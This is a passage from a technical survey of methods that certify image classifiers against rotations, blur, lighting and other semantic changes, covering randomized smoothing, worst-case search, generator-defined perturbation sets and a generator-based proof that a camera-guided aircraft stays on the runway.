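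The weak point is E. For small images, the team used interval arithmetic to cover every angle α an attacker might choose. This was too slow for ImageNet, so they took the largest error over ten random angles, and they say these certificates hold only against random attacks. With one E meant to hold for 99% of images, they certified 6% of ImageNet images at 30°. Estimating E separately for each test image raised this to 11%, or 16% with 200 angles. These figures are corrected from the first published results, which were affected by a programming error.

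A system that receives only the rotated image can't use an error bound E computed for each original. Pixel noise doesn't cause this problem, because a ball around the changed image also contains the original. For rotation, Fischer and colleagues work backwards from the received image to find a range for each pixel of any original that could have produced it, then bound the error over all images within those ranges. This gives the strongest guarantee of their methods, but it takes a lot of computation and the bounds are looser.

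### Resolvable and differentially resolvable transformations

Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with another parameter:

T(T(x, α), β) = T(x, γ(β))

γ may depend on α. For each α, it must be a one-to-one, continuously differentiable function of β whose Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) is never singular. If γ(β) = α + β, the transformation is additive and the radius formula applies directly. Gaussian blur is additive when the parameter is the squared radius of the blur. Shifts by whole pixels are additive if the software fills the gap with a reflection of the image, but not if it uses black, because whatever has left the frame is then lost.

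A combined change of contrast and brightness, e^k(x + b), is resolvable but not additive. Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁+k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂)

which is a single change with contrast parameter k₁ + k₂ and brightness parameter b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂. The formula leaves out clipping. Once a camera has cut a bright pixel off at 1, darkening the picture can't recover its value, and the two changes no longer combine into one.

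Rotation and scaling belong to a wider class. A transformation is differentially resolvable if some resolvable transformation ψ leads from its result at one parameter to its result at any other:

T(x, α) = ψ(T(x, β), δ)

where δ depends on x, α and β. TSS takes ψ to be the addition of pixel values, so the image at 31° is the image at 30° plus the difference between them. Most common image changes meet this definition. The difficulty is to show that the differences are small enough.

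For rotation, TSS therefore does not vote over random angles. It works as follows:

1. Spread N angles evenly over the range.
2. At each angle, smooth the network with pixel noise and compute the radius R within which no pixel change alters the vote.
3. Find an upper limit M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the closest of the N images.
4. Certify the range if every vote gives the right class and M is below the smallest R.

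Step 3 compares images at further angles in each gap and adds a margin from a Lipschitz constant, much as DeepG does for single pixels. This step doesn't run the network, so it can use a much finer grid. On CIFAR-10, one setting used 556 angles with 200 points per gap and took under two seconds. Because M holds for every angle in the range, the certificate covers any angle an attacker chooses from it. The only statistical uncertainty comes from the votes.

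Each vote uses up to 10,000 noisy copies, so 556 angles could require up to 5.6 million. In practice TSS needs far fewer, because it moves on to the next angle as soon as R is known to exceed M and stops checking an image at the first failure. An ImageNet image still took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

The risk of error is set at 0.1%. Testing many angles doesn't increase this risk, because for a certificate to be false, the classifier would have to pass at every angle, including one where it is actually too weak.

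### What TSS certified on ImageNet

The table gives results on 500 ImageNet test images. The last two columns show accuracy under the stronger attacks that Li and colleagues tried. The undefended network classifies 74.4% of unchanged images correctly.

| Change | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
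| Shift up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

The 30.4% for rotation was a large advance in 2021, when the methods that bound every layer could not handle ImageNet. But under attack by rotation, the smoothed classifier was hardly more accurate than the undefended network, and under scaling it was clearly worse. Li and colleagues explain that rotation and scaling are weak attacks and that smoothing lowers accuracy on ordinary images. For brightness and blur, smoothing improved both the guarantee and the accuracy under attack.

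### Later smoothing methods

Zoom blur and pixelation are harder because two applications don't combine into one and no convenient formula describes them. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a network to imitate such a change. One part encodes the parameter, another encodes the image, and a third turns the sum of the two codes into the changed image. The method adds noise with standard deviation s₁ to the parameter and noise with standard deviation s₂ to the sum. The radius is then

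r = (1/2M)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), with M = max √(1/s₁² + D²/s₂²)

This M is unrelated to the one in TSS. D measures how far the change is from being additive. If D is 0, the formula is the ordinary one. With s₁ = 0.25 and s₂ = 0.1, increasing D from 0 to 0.3 raises M from 4 to 5 and shrinks the radius by a fifth. Raising s₂ would recover some of the lost radius, but the extra noise makes the images harder to classify.

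On CIFAR-10, GSmooth had a certified accuracy of 44.6% for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur. The earlier methods in the comparison could not certify any of these three changes. For rotations of up to 10°, GSmooth's certified accuracy was 65.6%, below TSS's 70.6%. A further theorem gives a smaller radius that allows for the imitation error, provided the error stays below a known limit. Measuring the error on samples can't establish that limit, a problem that Refaeli and colleagues left unsolved for the wildfire detector's blur network.

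*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) addresses combinations of resolvable changes. It estimates numerically how fast the smoothed classifier's probabilities can change along a path through the parameters, which avoids a new derivation for each combination. It certified 46% of ImageNet images against brightness changes of up to 0.2 combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels each way, compared with 2% for TSS. Adding contrast changes cut the figure to 6%, even with shifts of only 15 pixels, because the right class often got less than half the votes.

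Progress on larger combinations is hard to judge. General Lipschitz reports 20% certified accuracy for blur, shifts, brightness and contrast together. TSS had already reached 32.8% for the same four changes, with wider ranges for at least the last three, though the networks and sampling distributions differed. The 99.9% confidence stated in General Lipschitz covers only the vote, not the error in the numerical estimate. Neither newer method improves on TSS for ImageNet rotations, since GSmooth was tested only on images up to CIFAR size and General Lipschitz doesn't handle rotation.

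*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) derives the noise from the training data instead of from a chosen transformation. For each image, the method finds the 500 most similar training images and shapes the noise by the directions in which these differ. The same radius formula then certifies an ellipsoid that is long in directions where the neighbours vary a lot. On a smile detector for photographs of faces, the method certified 86% of images at the highest noise setting. Ordinary smoothing certified 45%, and only because it always answered "no smile". Part of this gap arises because the new method's noise is weaker than ordinary smoothing's at the same setting.

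The noisy faces shown as examples have altered mouths, eyes and hair, but they lie far outside the certified region. With 100 votes, the radius can't exceed 1.5 times the noise setting, whereas noise in 500 directions has a typical length of about 22 times that setting. The region is also harder to interpret than a range of rotation angles. If the neighbours differ mainly in how much they smile, moving in one of the certified directions may change the correct answer. The certificate also requires the noise to keep the shape chosen for the original image. If a deployed system receives a changed image and looks up that image's neighbours instead, it is running a different classifier, which the certificate doesn't cover.

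### Searching for the worst case

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, which queries the original network without adding noise. GeoRobust measures the margin between the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class at the centre of the parameter box, then repeatedly divides promising boxes into thirds and queries the new centres. On a ResNet50 for ImageNet, this took 2.4 seconds per image for one parameter and 4.5 for four. The paper cites 1,201 seconds for TSS with one parameter.

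If the network is Lipschitz continuous, the search is guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the worst margin with enough queries. Reaching an accuracy of ε with n parameters can take on the order of (K/ε)ⁿ rounds, where K is the Lipschitz constant. GeoRobust has no value for K, so it can't determine when it has run enough rounds.

GeoRobust estimates the worst-case margin. It multiplies the steepest slope seen between queried points by the size of the box around the point with the lowest margin found, then subtracts the product from that margin. If the result is positive, GeoRobust counts the image as verified. This is correct if the box contains the true worst case and the margin falls no faster inside it than the observed slope, but GeoRobust doesn't prove either condition.

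Suppose the first three queries, at −6°, 0° and 6°, give margins of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The steepest observed slope is 0.1/6 per degree and each box extends 3° from its centre, so the estimated lower limit is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The real margin could still drop to −0.1 at 3° and return to 0.5 at 6°. More queries make missing such a drop less likely but don't rule it out.

On TSS's CIFAR-10 network, GeoRobust reported 74.8% for rotations of up to 10°, the same as a dense grid search. On ImageNet, for rotation, shifts and scaling together, GeoRobust and the grid search both gave 46%, while random sampling missed some failures and gave 49%. A grid can also miss a narrow failure, although Wang and colleagues treat its result as the correct answer. The agreement is good evidence that GeoRobust finds bad cases quickly, which makes it a strong testing tool, but its estimate is still not a proof.

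### Why some researchers accept only deterministic proofs

Batten and colleagues set smoothing aside because it provides "only" probabilistic certificates, and Yang and colleagues also aim for deterministic ones. Hao and colleagues object that deterministic methods perform poorly on realistic datasets.

The chance of a false certificate seems the weaker objection. With 1,000 unanimous votes and s = 10°, cutting that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million only reduces the radius from 24.6° to about 22°. Deterministic verifiers can also be wrong, through rounding errors or bugs. A query-based estimate, by contrast, comes with no stated probability of being wrong.

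A more serious difficulty is that the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, makes the same point. The original network may still fail at an angle inside the certified range, so a manufacturer who wants a guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier. If it votes over 1,000 copies of each image, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would need 30,000 network runs a second. A vote over fewer copies takes less computation, but it more often ends without a clear winner, and the system then has to abstain.

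## Sets of images defined by a generative model

No short formula turns a photograph of a face into the same face seen from the side. The photograph doesn't show the far ear or the depth of the nose, so software that turned the head would have to guess them. Snow hides different parts of a road sign in every snowfall, and ageing changes skin, hair and the shape of the face together. But photographs of such changes exist, and a generator can learn from them. Given an image x and a short list of latent variables z, it produces a changed image g(z, x). The perturbation set is then

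S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

The allowed values of the latent variable z form the latent region. A verifier can treat the generator g as extra layers in front of the network, as it does for brightness changes. Unlike a brightness offset, a latent variable has no predefined meaning, so someone has to find out which images the set contains.

### How the generators learn

Most of this work uses one of two designs. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers called latent variables into images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell those images from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images. A GAN does not supply the latent variables for an existing photograph, so users have to search for them or train another network to estimate them.

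A variational autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an image to a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable. Training samples a latent vector z from the normal distribution with these parameters, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from z. The loss combines the reconstruction error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a reference distribution, usually a standard normal. The KL term keeps the encodings close together around zero. Most points near zero then decode to plausible images, so a ball or box in the latent space is a sensible set to verify.

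Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train a conditional autoencoder on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same scene in different light. The decoder also receives x, so it only has to learn the change. Another network sees x alone and predicts a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the latent variables. The set is

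S(x) = {g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε}

### Two tests of a learned set

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have. It has the necessary subset property for a pair (x, x̃), with approximation error at most δ, if

there is an x′ in S(x) with d(x′, x̃) < δ

where d is a distance such as the mean squared error. In other words, the set contains something close to the real changed image.

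The sufficient likelihood property concerns how probable the real change is. Let p_ε be a probability distribution over the latent region, and let each z define a distribution p_θ over images with θ = g(z, x), such as a normal distribution centred on the generated image. The property holds with likelihood at least δ if

E[p_θ(x̃)] ≥ δ, with z drawn from p_ε

The necessary subset property measures coverage but not validity. A pixel ball of radius 1 contains every image, so it satisfies the property with zero error. Sufficient likelihood penalises a set that spreads its probability over every possible image, but it is an average, so a small part of the latent region can produce images with the wrong label and hardly affect the score. A proof has to cover that part too.

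Their theorem assumes that training has reached certain thresholds. The average log-likelihood of the changed image is at least R, and the KL divergence is at most ½ΣKᵢ, with one Kᵢ for each latent variable. Let m be the number of pixel values, and let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution over the latent variables. The theorem says that the latent region of radius

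ε = Br + √(ΣKᵢ)

contains a point whose image has a squared error of at most

δ = −(2R + m·log 2π) / (1 − α)

B is a constant that depends on the Kᵢ. The numerator is an upper limit on the average squared error of the rebuilt images. With α = 0.1, the closest image in the region therefore has an error of at most 1.11 times that limit. A second theorem bounds the average error over the region by the same quantity times a constant that grows exponentially with the Kᵢ and r.

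Under the theorem, good training is enough to guarantee coverage, but the required radius can be large. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions below, the measured KL divergence averages 69.3. For an average pair, ΣKᵢ is therefore at least 138.6, and its square root alone is at least about 11.8. The robustness tests used smaller radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them. Wong and Kolter chose these radii because they contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the encodings, respectively.

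For coverage in practice, one has to rely on measured errors:

| Learned changes | Closest image found in the region | Average image in the region | Rebuilt image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, shift and skew (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Blur, weather and digital corruptions (CIFAR-10) | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.004 |

If these are mean squared errors on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 means that pixel values typically differ by about 0.07, or 18 steps out of 255. That is more than twice the usual pixel-ball radius of 8/255, so a proof over the learned set can easily fail to cover the real image that the set is meant to represent.

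The lighting experiment used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material at each point of the image. Wong and Kolter searched the latent region for the lighting that most harmed the network's predictions. At a radius of 17, accuracy under this attack was 14.9% for a network trained under one fixed lighting angle, 27.1% for one trained on all the photographs, and 35.4% for one trained against the worst lighting found in the region. The attack may have missed even worse lighting. Under the real lighting changes in the test set, the network trained against the worst lighting scored 41.7%, compared with 45.2% for the network trained on all the photographs. Wong and Kolter also used randomised smoothing over the latent variables to obtain certificates.

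### Robustness over everything a generator can draw

A set built around one photograph gives no guarantee for the next photograph. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore drop the original image and use one generator G_c for each class c. A classifier C is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class c,

P( C(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where z is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Each small region around z needs a proof, but a share δ of the regions may fail.

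Estimating that probability to within about 0.01 requires drawing 10,000 values of z and running a verifier on each region, which takes a week at a minute per run. Fijalkow and Gupta considered this infeasible and searched for counterexamples instead, which took less than a minute.

They did measure the share of generated digits that each classifier gets right, without using the regions. One small network scored 99.79% on the MNIST test set, 98.89% on digits from an ordinary GAN, and 92.82% on digits from a GAN trained on rotated, sheared and shifted examples. The six-point drop between the two GANs suggests that a generator's training data can affect the score considerably. Two GANs trained on separate halves of a larger dataset gave almost the same scores, which they take as evidence that the choice of generator matters little.

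The labels are also uncertain. Five people looked at 100 generated digits and identified 96 correctly. The other four were "rubbish" or looked like a different digit. A classifier that scores well above 96% probably gives the intended label to some images that people can't read.

### Following a line through both networks

The simplest latent region is a line between two encodings. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image. If the head is turned slightly to one side, the points on this line decode to faces at angles in between.

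Ordinary verifiers do badly on this set because they enclose the images in a convex region. As with hue shifts, they then also have to prove the property for averages of the images, which here include a face with two noses, as in a double exposure.

Mirman and colleagues track how the line changes as it passes through both networks. A weighted sum maps a straight segment to another straight segment. A ReLU neuron bends a segment only where the neuron's input crosses zero, so the method splits the segment there. The resulting chain of segments represents the output exactly. The number of segments can grow exponentially with depth, especially in a good generator, so their tool, ApproxLine (GenProve in later papers), replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes.

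Each piece has a weight equal to its share of the original line. In an example from the paper, a chain of four segments connects the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), and the segments have weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A ReLU layer sets the negative coordinates to zero and splits two of the segments, making six in total. The tool covers the first five with a box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5) and gives the box a weight of 0.6. In the next layer, every point in the box gets the right answer, but at least one point on the remaining segment gets a wrong one. The property therefore fails for the line as a whole, but it certainly holds on at least 60% of it.

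This percentage is a proved bound, so it has no sampling error. The tests used 64 × 64 pixel photographs of celebrities, a decoder with 74,128 neurons and an attribute detector with 24,676. The upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and each run took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory, and a convex method proved nothing.

For the turning head, the tool proved that at least 32 of the detector's 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole line. In another test, moving along the line added a moustache to a face. The tool proved that the answer for "bald" never changed and that the answer for "no beard" stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

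The restriction to a line is severe because a head can turn and tilt while the light changes, but a line through the latent space covers only one combination of these changes at each point.

### Sigmoid outputs

Following a line exactly also requires piecewise linear networks. Many image generators end in a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. A verifier can't split this smooth curve into a few exactly linear cases, and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072 sigmoids, one for each pixel value.

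Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, start with a rough approximation and improve it only where a proof fails:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and run a verifier.
2. If the verifier finds no counterexample, the property holds for the real network too.
3. If it finds one, check whether every sigmoid output in it agrees with the real function. If so, the counterexample is genuine.
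4. Otherwise, add tighter bounds that exclude it, and run the verifier again.

Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between −4 and 4, and the verifier proposes an output of 0.7 for an input of 0, where the real output is 0.5. The method adds an upper bound that passes through 0.5 at zero, with a slope of 0.12 to the left and 0.25 to the right. This bound stays above the sigmoid over the whole range and excludes the false output. Each bend adds another case for the verifier to check, so the method adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit each round after that.

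The gain was modest. For learned shear on one pair of MNIST networks, the average certified radius was 0.104 with linear bounds alone, 0.139 with branch and bound, and 0.157 with refinement. For learned fog on CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287.

Wu and colleagues then trained a conditional autoencoder for each type of change and tested ordinary classifiers on 100 correctly classified images, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table shows how many images they certified.

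| Learned change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (MNIST) | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Scaling (MNIST) | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Rotation (MNIST) | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear (MNIST) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Blur (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog (CIFAR-10) | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Despite the paper's title, software produced all of these changes, and most of them have usable formulas. A formula for rotation lets engineers specify a range in degrees and doesn't depend on how well a generator learned to rotate digits. The experiments are better read as a test of the method, and engineers would need that method for changes such as real snow.

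For learned shear at a radius of 0.1, training on the generator's images raised the share of correctly classified digits that Wu and colleagues certified from 62.4% to 86.6%. Average accuracy was a poor guide to the worst case here. A network trained to ignore differences between data sources was about as accurate on generated images as one trained against pixel attacks (78.7% versus 79.5%), but its certified share was only half as large (37.0% versus 73.8%).

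### Keeping the pixels out of the proof

A generator expands a few latent variables into thousands of pixel values, which the classifier then reduces to a few scores. The verifier's bounds loosen in both steps. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, avoid bounding the pixel values by giving the generator and the classifier a shared encoder. The encoder turns an image into latent variables, from which the generator produces an image and a smaller network predicts the class. The verifier only has to bound the smaller network's output over a range of latent variables. The system, AuditAI, trains all the parts together, with losses for accuracy, ease of verification and the quality of the generated images.

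This made proofs possible for large photographs, chest X-rays and faces. Verified error, the share of test images for which the proof fails, rose quickly with the radius. On 100 ImageNet classes, it was 20% at a radius of 0.005 and 89% at 0.02. For a pneumonia classifier, Bharadhwaj and colleagues also ran an independent pneumonia detector on 1,000 generated X-rays at each radius:

| Radius | Verified error | Independent detector agrees with the intended label |
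|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 81% |
| 2.0 | 43% | 75% |

The detector itself makes mistakes, but the falling agreement suggests that wider regions contain more X-rays with the wrong label. In a separate study, people shown a real and a generated X-ray couldn't tell which was real at radii up to 1.0, but at 4.0 they were right more than 70% of the time. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use this result to limit the ranges they report. This is a sensible check on realism, but a realistic X-ray of a healthy lung still doesn't belong in a set labelled "pneumonia".

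AuditAI requires training the classifier together with the generator. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) instead divides an existing classifier in two. The early layers turn the image into a list of features, and the later layers turn the features into a class. The method attaches an invertible encoder to the features, so that each latent point corresponds to exactly one list of features. The verifier takes a latent region, runs the encoder backwards to get features, and bounds the outputs of the later layers. The method needs a decoder only for training and for showing counterexamples as images.

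They used a network that classifies faces by gender to compare this with the usual arrangement. Each of 100 cases used a line between the encodings of a photograph and its mirror image.

| What the verifier had to bound | Neurons with nonlinear outputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and whole classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Deeper decoder and whole classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
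| Largest decoder and whole classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| Inverted encoder (32 latent variables) and later layers | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Inverted encoder (192 latent variables) and later layers | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 |

The largest of the three decoders produced the most realistic images, but the verifier could not prove any cases with it. This is why proofs through a generator have mostly used small generators with blurry output.

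The two routes start from the same photographs but define different sets of images, and the classifier is robust more often on the shorter route's set. With the small decoder, the verifier left no cases undecided and found real counterexamples in 39. The rise from 61 proofs to 99 therefore doesn't mean that the shorter route is better at finding proofs. The table doesn't show which set is closer to real turning heads.

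The extra encoder works on the classifier's own features, so the classifier helps define the set used to judge it. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge this concern and reply that one can regard the early layers as part of an independent encoder. They also say they don't solve the problem of loose or incomplete encodings, in which a latent region may include images without the intended change or leave out images with it.

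Regions with many free dimensions remain difficult to verify even when a generative model defines them. When all 32 latent variables could vary at once, the largest radius that could be verified was 0.01, and only in fewer than 10% of cases.

### Larger generators and diffusion models

Verifiers have faced bigger generators since 2023, when the vehicle-distance benchmark with five inputs entered the verification competition.

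Diffusion models, which produce most of today's realistic synthetic images, pose a harder problem. They start with random noise and run a large denoising network on it many times. A proof would have to bound the output of every run, and the looseness of each bound would widen the input range of the next run. The starting noise also has about as many values as the image, or as a compressed version of it, so splitting the latent region would be nearly as impractical as splitting a pixel ball.

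None of the projects described here gives a sound proof through a diffusion model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) again presents Wu and colleagues' refinement method and still evaluates it on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### When a change of pose also changes the person

Suppose a latent direction turns a head by 30° but also gradually changes the face into someone else's. A face-matching network should output "same person" at one end of the line and "different person" at the other, so a proof that it always outputs "same person" would show that it makes a mistake. If the network correctly outputs "different person" for the new face, the verifier reports a counterexample, and an engineer may conclude that the network fails on turned heads.

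Such mixtures are likely when features occur together in the training photographs. If older people in the photographs wear glasses more often, a direction learned for ageing may also add glasses. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out that gender may also change along a line between two faces at different angles. The images between a digit and a copy rotated by 30° might include one rotated by 90°.

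Their tool, GCert, is designed to prevent both problems. For independence, it uses the generator's Jacobian matrix J, which describes how the generated image responds to small changes in each latent variable. Factorising JᵀJ gives perpendicular directions and separates those that change the image from those that have almost no effect. To change only the eyes, GCert takes a direction that affects the eye region and removes any component that would change the rest of the picture.

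For continuity, GCert retrains the generator with an added loss. It picks two latent points z₀ and z₁ and a point z a fraction λ of the way between them, and penalises the length of

λ·g(z₁) + (1 − λ)·g(z₀) − g(z)

The tool can also replace a generator's sigmoid outputs with ReLU neurons, which lets a verifier follow a latent line exactly. Yuan and colleagues used ExactLine, an earlier tool that follows lines without replacing segments with boxes, to compute how far 100 MNIST digits could rotate before a classifier's answer changed. The average was 41.1° for a simple network and 90.0° for a deeper one trained on transformed digits. For pairs of face photographs, they used Mirman and colleagues' tool. A face matcher provably kept its answer on at least 97.6% of a change in head orientation, but on at most 69.7% of a change to the eyes.

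Yuan and colleagues describe these proofs as sound and complete for the intended changes, which is too strong a claim. Their argument requires the latent line to contain every intended image and no others, and they derive this from continuity and independence. But a training loss encourages continuity without guaranteeing it, and even a perfectly smooth generator can leave out real images. The added loss also reaches zero only when the halfway image is the pixel-by-pixel average of the two ends, the same double exposure that Mirman and colleagues wanted to avoid, so the ordinary training loss has to counteract it.

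Perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent meanings either. The Jacobian describes only small steps from one point, so a direction that at first only turns the head may change the face further along. In tests of rotation, shift, scaling and shear on simple digits, intermediate images stayed within the expected limits in all 10,000 checks. The researchers couldn't run an equivalent test on faces because identity can't be measured the way an angle can.

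GCert's pixel bounds for rotated digits were about 40% narrower than DeepG's. But DeepG's bounds have to enclose every image that the rotation formula produces, while GCert's enclose only the images its generator produces. If the generator misses some rotated images, leaving them out narrows GCert's bounds without making them more accurate.

Wu and colleagues recommend that people examine the decoded images of counterexamples to decide whether the network or the generator is at fault. This helps, but only when verification fails. A successful proof produces no counterexample to examine, so an image of the wrong person can stay in the set unnoticed.

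### A radius without a unit

A latent radius of 0.1 can allow different amounts of change in different photographs, whereas a rotation of 10° is the same for all of them. Wu and colleagues multiply the radius by σ(x), so if σ is 0.5 for one photograph and 2 for another, the same radius allows four times as much movement for the second. They note that certified radii are therefore relative to both the image and the generator. In their results, the classifier passed 89 cases of brightness and one of rotation at radius 0.5. The rotation set may contain larger changes, so these counts don't show that the classifier is weaker against rotation.

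Adding a new first layer that doubles the latent variables to the generative model would halve every certified radius without changing the sets of images.

How much of a generator's output a given radius covers also depends on the number of latent variables. If each variable follows a standard normal distribution, the range from −0.5 to 0.5 contains 38% of the values of one variable, but a box of that width in eight variables contains only 0.05% of the combinations. A radius that seems large may therefore cover a tiny share of what the generator learned.

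Wong and Kolter use percentiles of real encodings, which at least relate the radius to data. For pose, one could decode many points, measure the angles in the resulting images and report the proof in degrees, though the measurements would only cover the points tried. A generator can avoid the problem for some inputs by taking physical quantities directly, such as the position of a taxiing aircraft in metres.

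## The aircraft taxiing proof: a generator in place of the camera

An aircraft that steers itself by camera takes a new picture every second. The system is a closed loop, because how the aircraft steers after one picture affects the next. To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, a verifier needs to know which images the camera could take from every position the aircraft could reach. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used a generator to produce those images from the aircraft's position and heading. The generator is a perception surrogate, a model that replaces the real camera and scene during verification. With it, they proved that a simulated aircraft stays on the runway from many starting positions and that the controller steers it towards the centre.

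### The aircraft and its camera

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. It taxies at 5 m/s along a runway at Grant County International Airport, with a camera on its right wing. Its state has two variables: the crosstrack position p, which is its signed distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. The aircraft leaves the runway if |p| exceeds 10 m.

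Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, designed the network that reads the pictures. A colour picture of 200 × 360 pixels contains 216,000 values, so they first made it much smaller:

1. Crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. Resize the rest to 128 × 256 pixels and convert it to grey.
3. Divide it into boxes of 16 × 16 pixels and average the 16 brightest pixels in each.
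4. Shift all the values so that their mean is 0.5.

This leaves 8 × 16 = 128 grey values. Using only the brightest pixels keeps thin painted lines visible, and the shift removes differences in overall brightness. The network has 32 ReLU neurons and estimates the position and heading as p̂ and θ̂.

In 400 simulated runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was on average 0.287 m from the centreline after 20 seconds and never more than 1.015 m away. The team then searched for small pixel changes that would steer it off course, and found that changing each pixel by up to 0.028 over 26 pictures was enough. The network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. But the search allowed any change within the pixel ball, so a real camera might never produce the changes it found.

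For their proof, Katz and colleagues used the steering law

φ = −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂

where φ is the steering angle in degrees, p̂ is in metres and θ̂ is in degrees. The aircraft then moves according to

new p = p + v·Δt·sin θ
new θ = θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

The speed v is 5 m/s, and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m. Cai, Fan and Bak later re-ran the proof in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). They give the time step Δt as 0.05 seconds and say the controller updates the steering once a second, so each steering angle lasts for 20 steps.

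Suppose the aircraft is 4 m from the centreline, parallel to it, and the network estimates both numbers perfectly. The steering angle is −0.74 × 4 = −2.96°, about 3° back towards the centre. Since v/L is 1 per second and tan 2.96° is 0.0517, the heading changes by 0.0517 radians per second, or 2.96°. In the first step the position stays at 4 m, because sin 0 is 0, and the heading becomes −0.15°. After a full second the heading is −2.96° and the position is 3.88 m. The next picture then gives a steering angle of

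−0.74 × 3.88 − 0.44 × (−2.96) = −1.57°

The second term weakens the steering because the aircraft already points inwards. The aircraft is 2.2 m from the centreline after 5 seconds and 0.7 m after 10.

With imperfect estimates, the aircraft can settle to one side of the centreline, where the two terms of the steering law cancel. For example, if the network estimates the heading as 1° when it is 0°, the aircraft settles 0.44/0.74 = 0.59 m from the centreline. A proof therefore needs to bound the steering for every picture the network might receive in each state.

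### Training a generator and copying it into a smaller one

Katz and colleagues trained a conditional GAN on 10,000 simulator images. The generator in a conditional GAN takes known facts about the image as input along with its latent variables, and the discriminator classifies whether the image both looks real and fits those facts. Here the facts were the crosstrack position p and the heading θ. Two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, represented all other differences between images. During training, each latent variable was drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1.

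Their best generator was a deep convolutional network, which was too complicated for the verifier. They therefore used distillation, training a small network to produce the same image as the large generator from the same four inputs. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no discriminator, because the large generator provides the correct output for each input.

The small generator has four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, count 232,000 parameters in it, compared with 2.76 million in the convolutional design. They also measured how much quality was lost in the copying. On 1,002 simulator images, with both latent variables set to zero, the small generator had a root mean square error of 0.0407 per pixel, compared with 0.0414 for a convolutional generator that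 they retrained from the original code. The comparison favours the small generator, because the network it copied had trained on those 1,002 images and the retrained one had not. Even so, distillation seems to have reduced quality very little.

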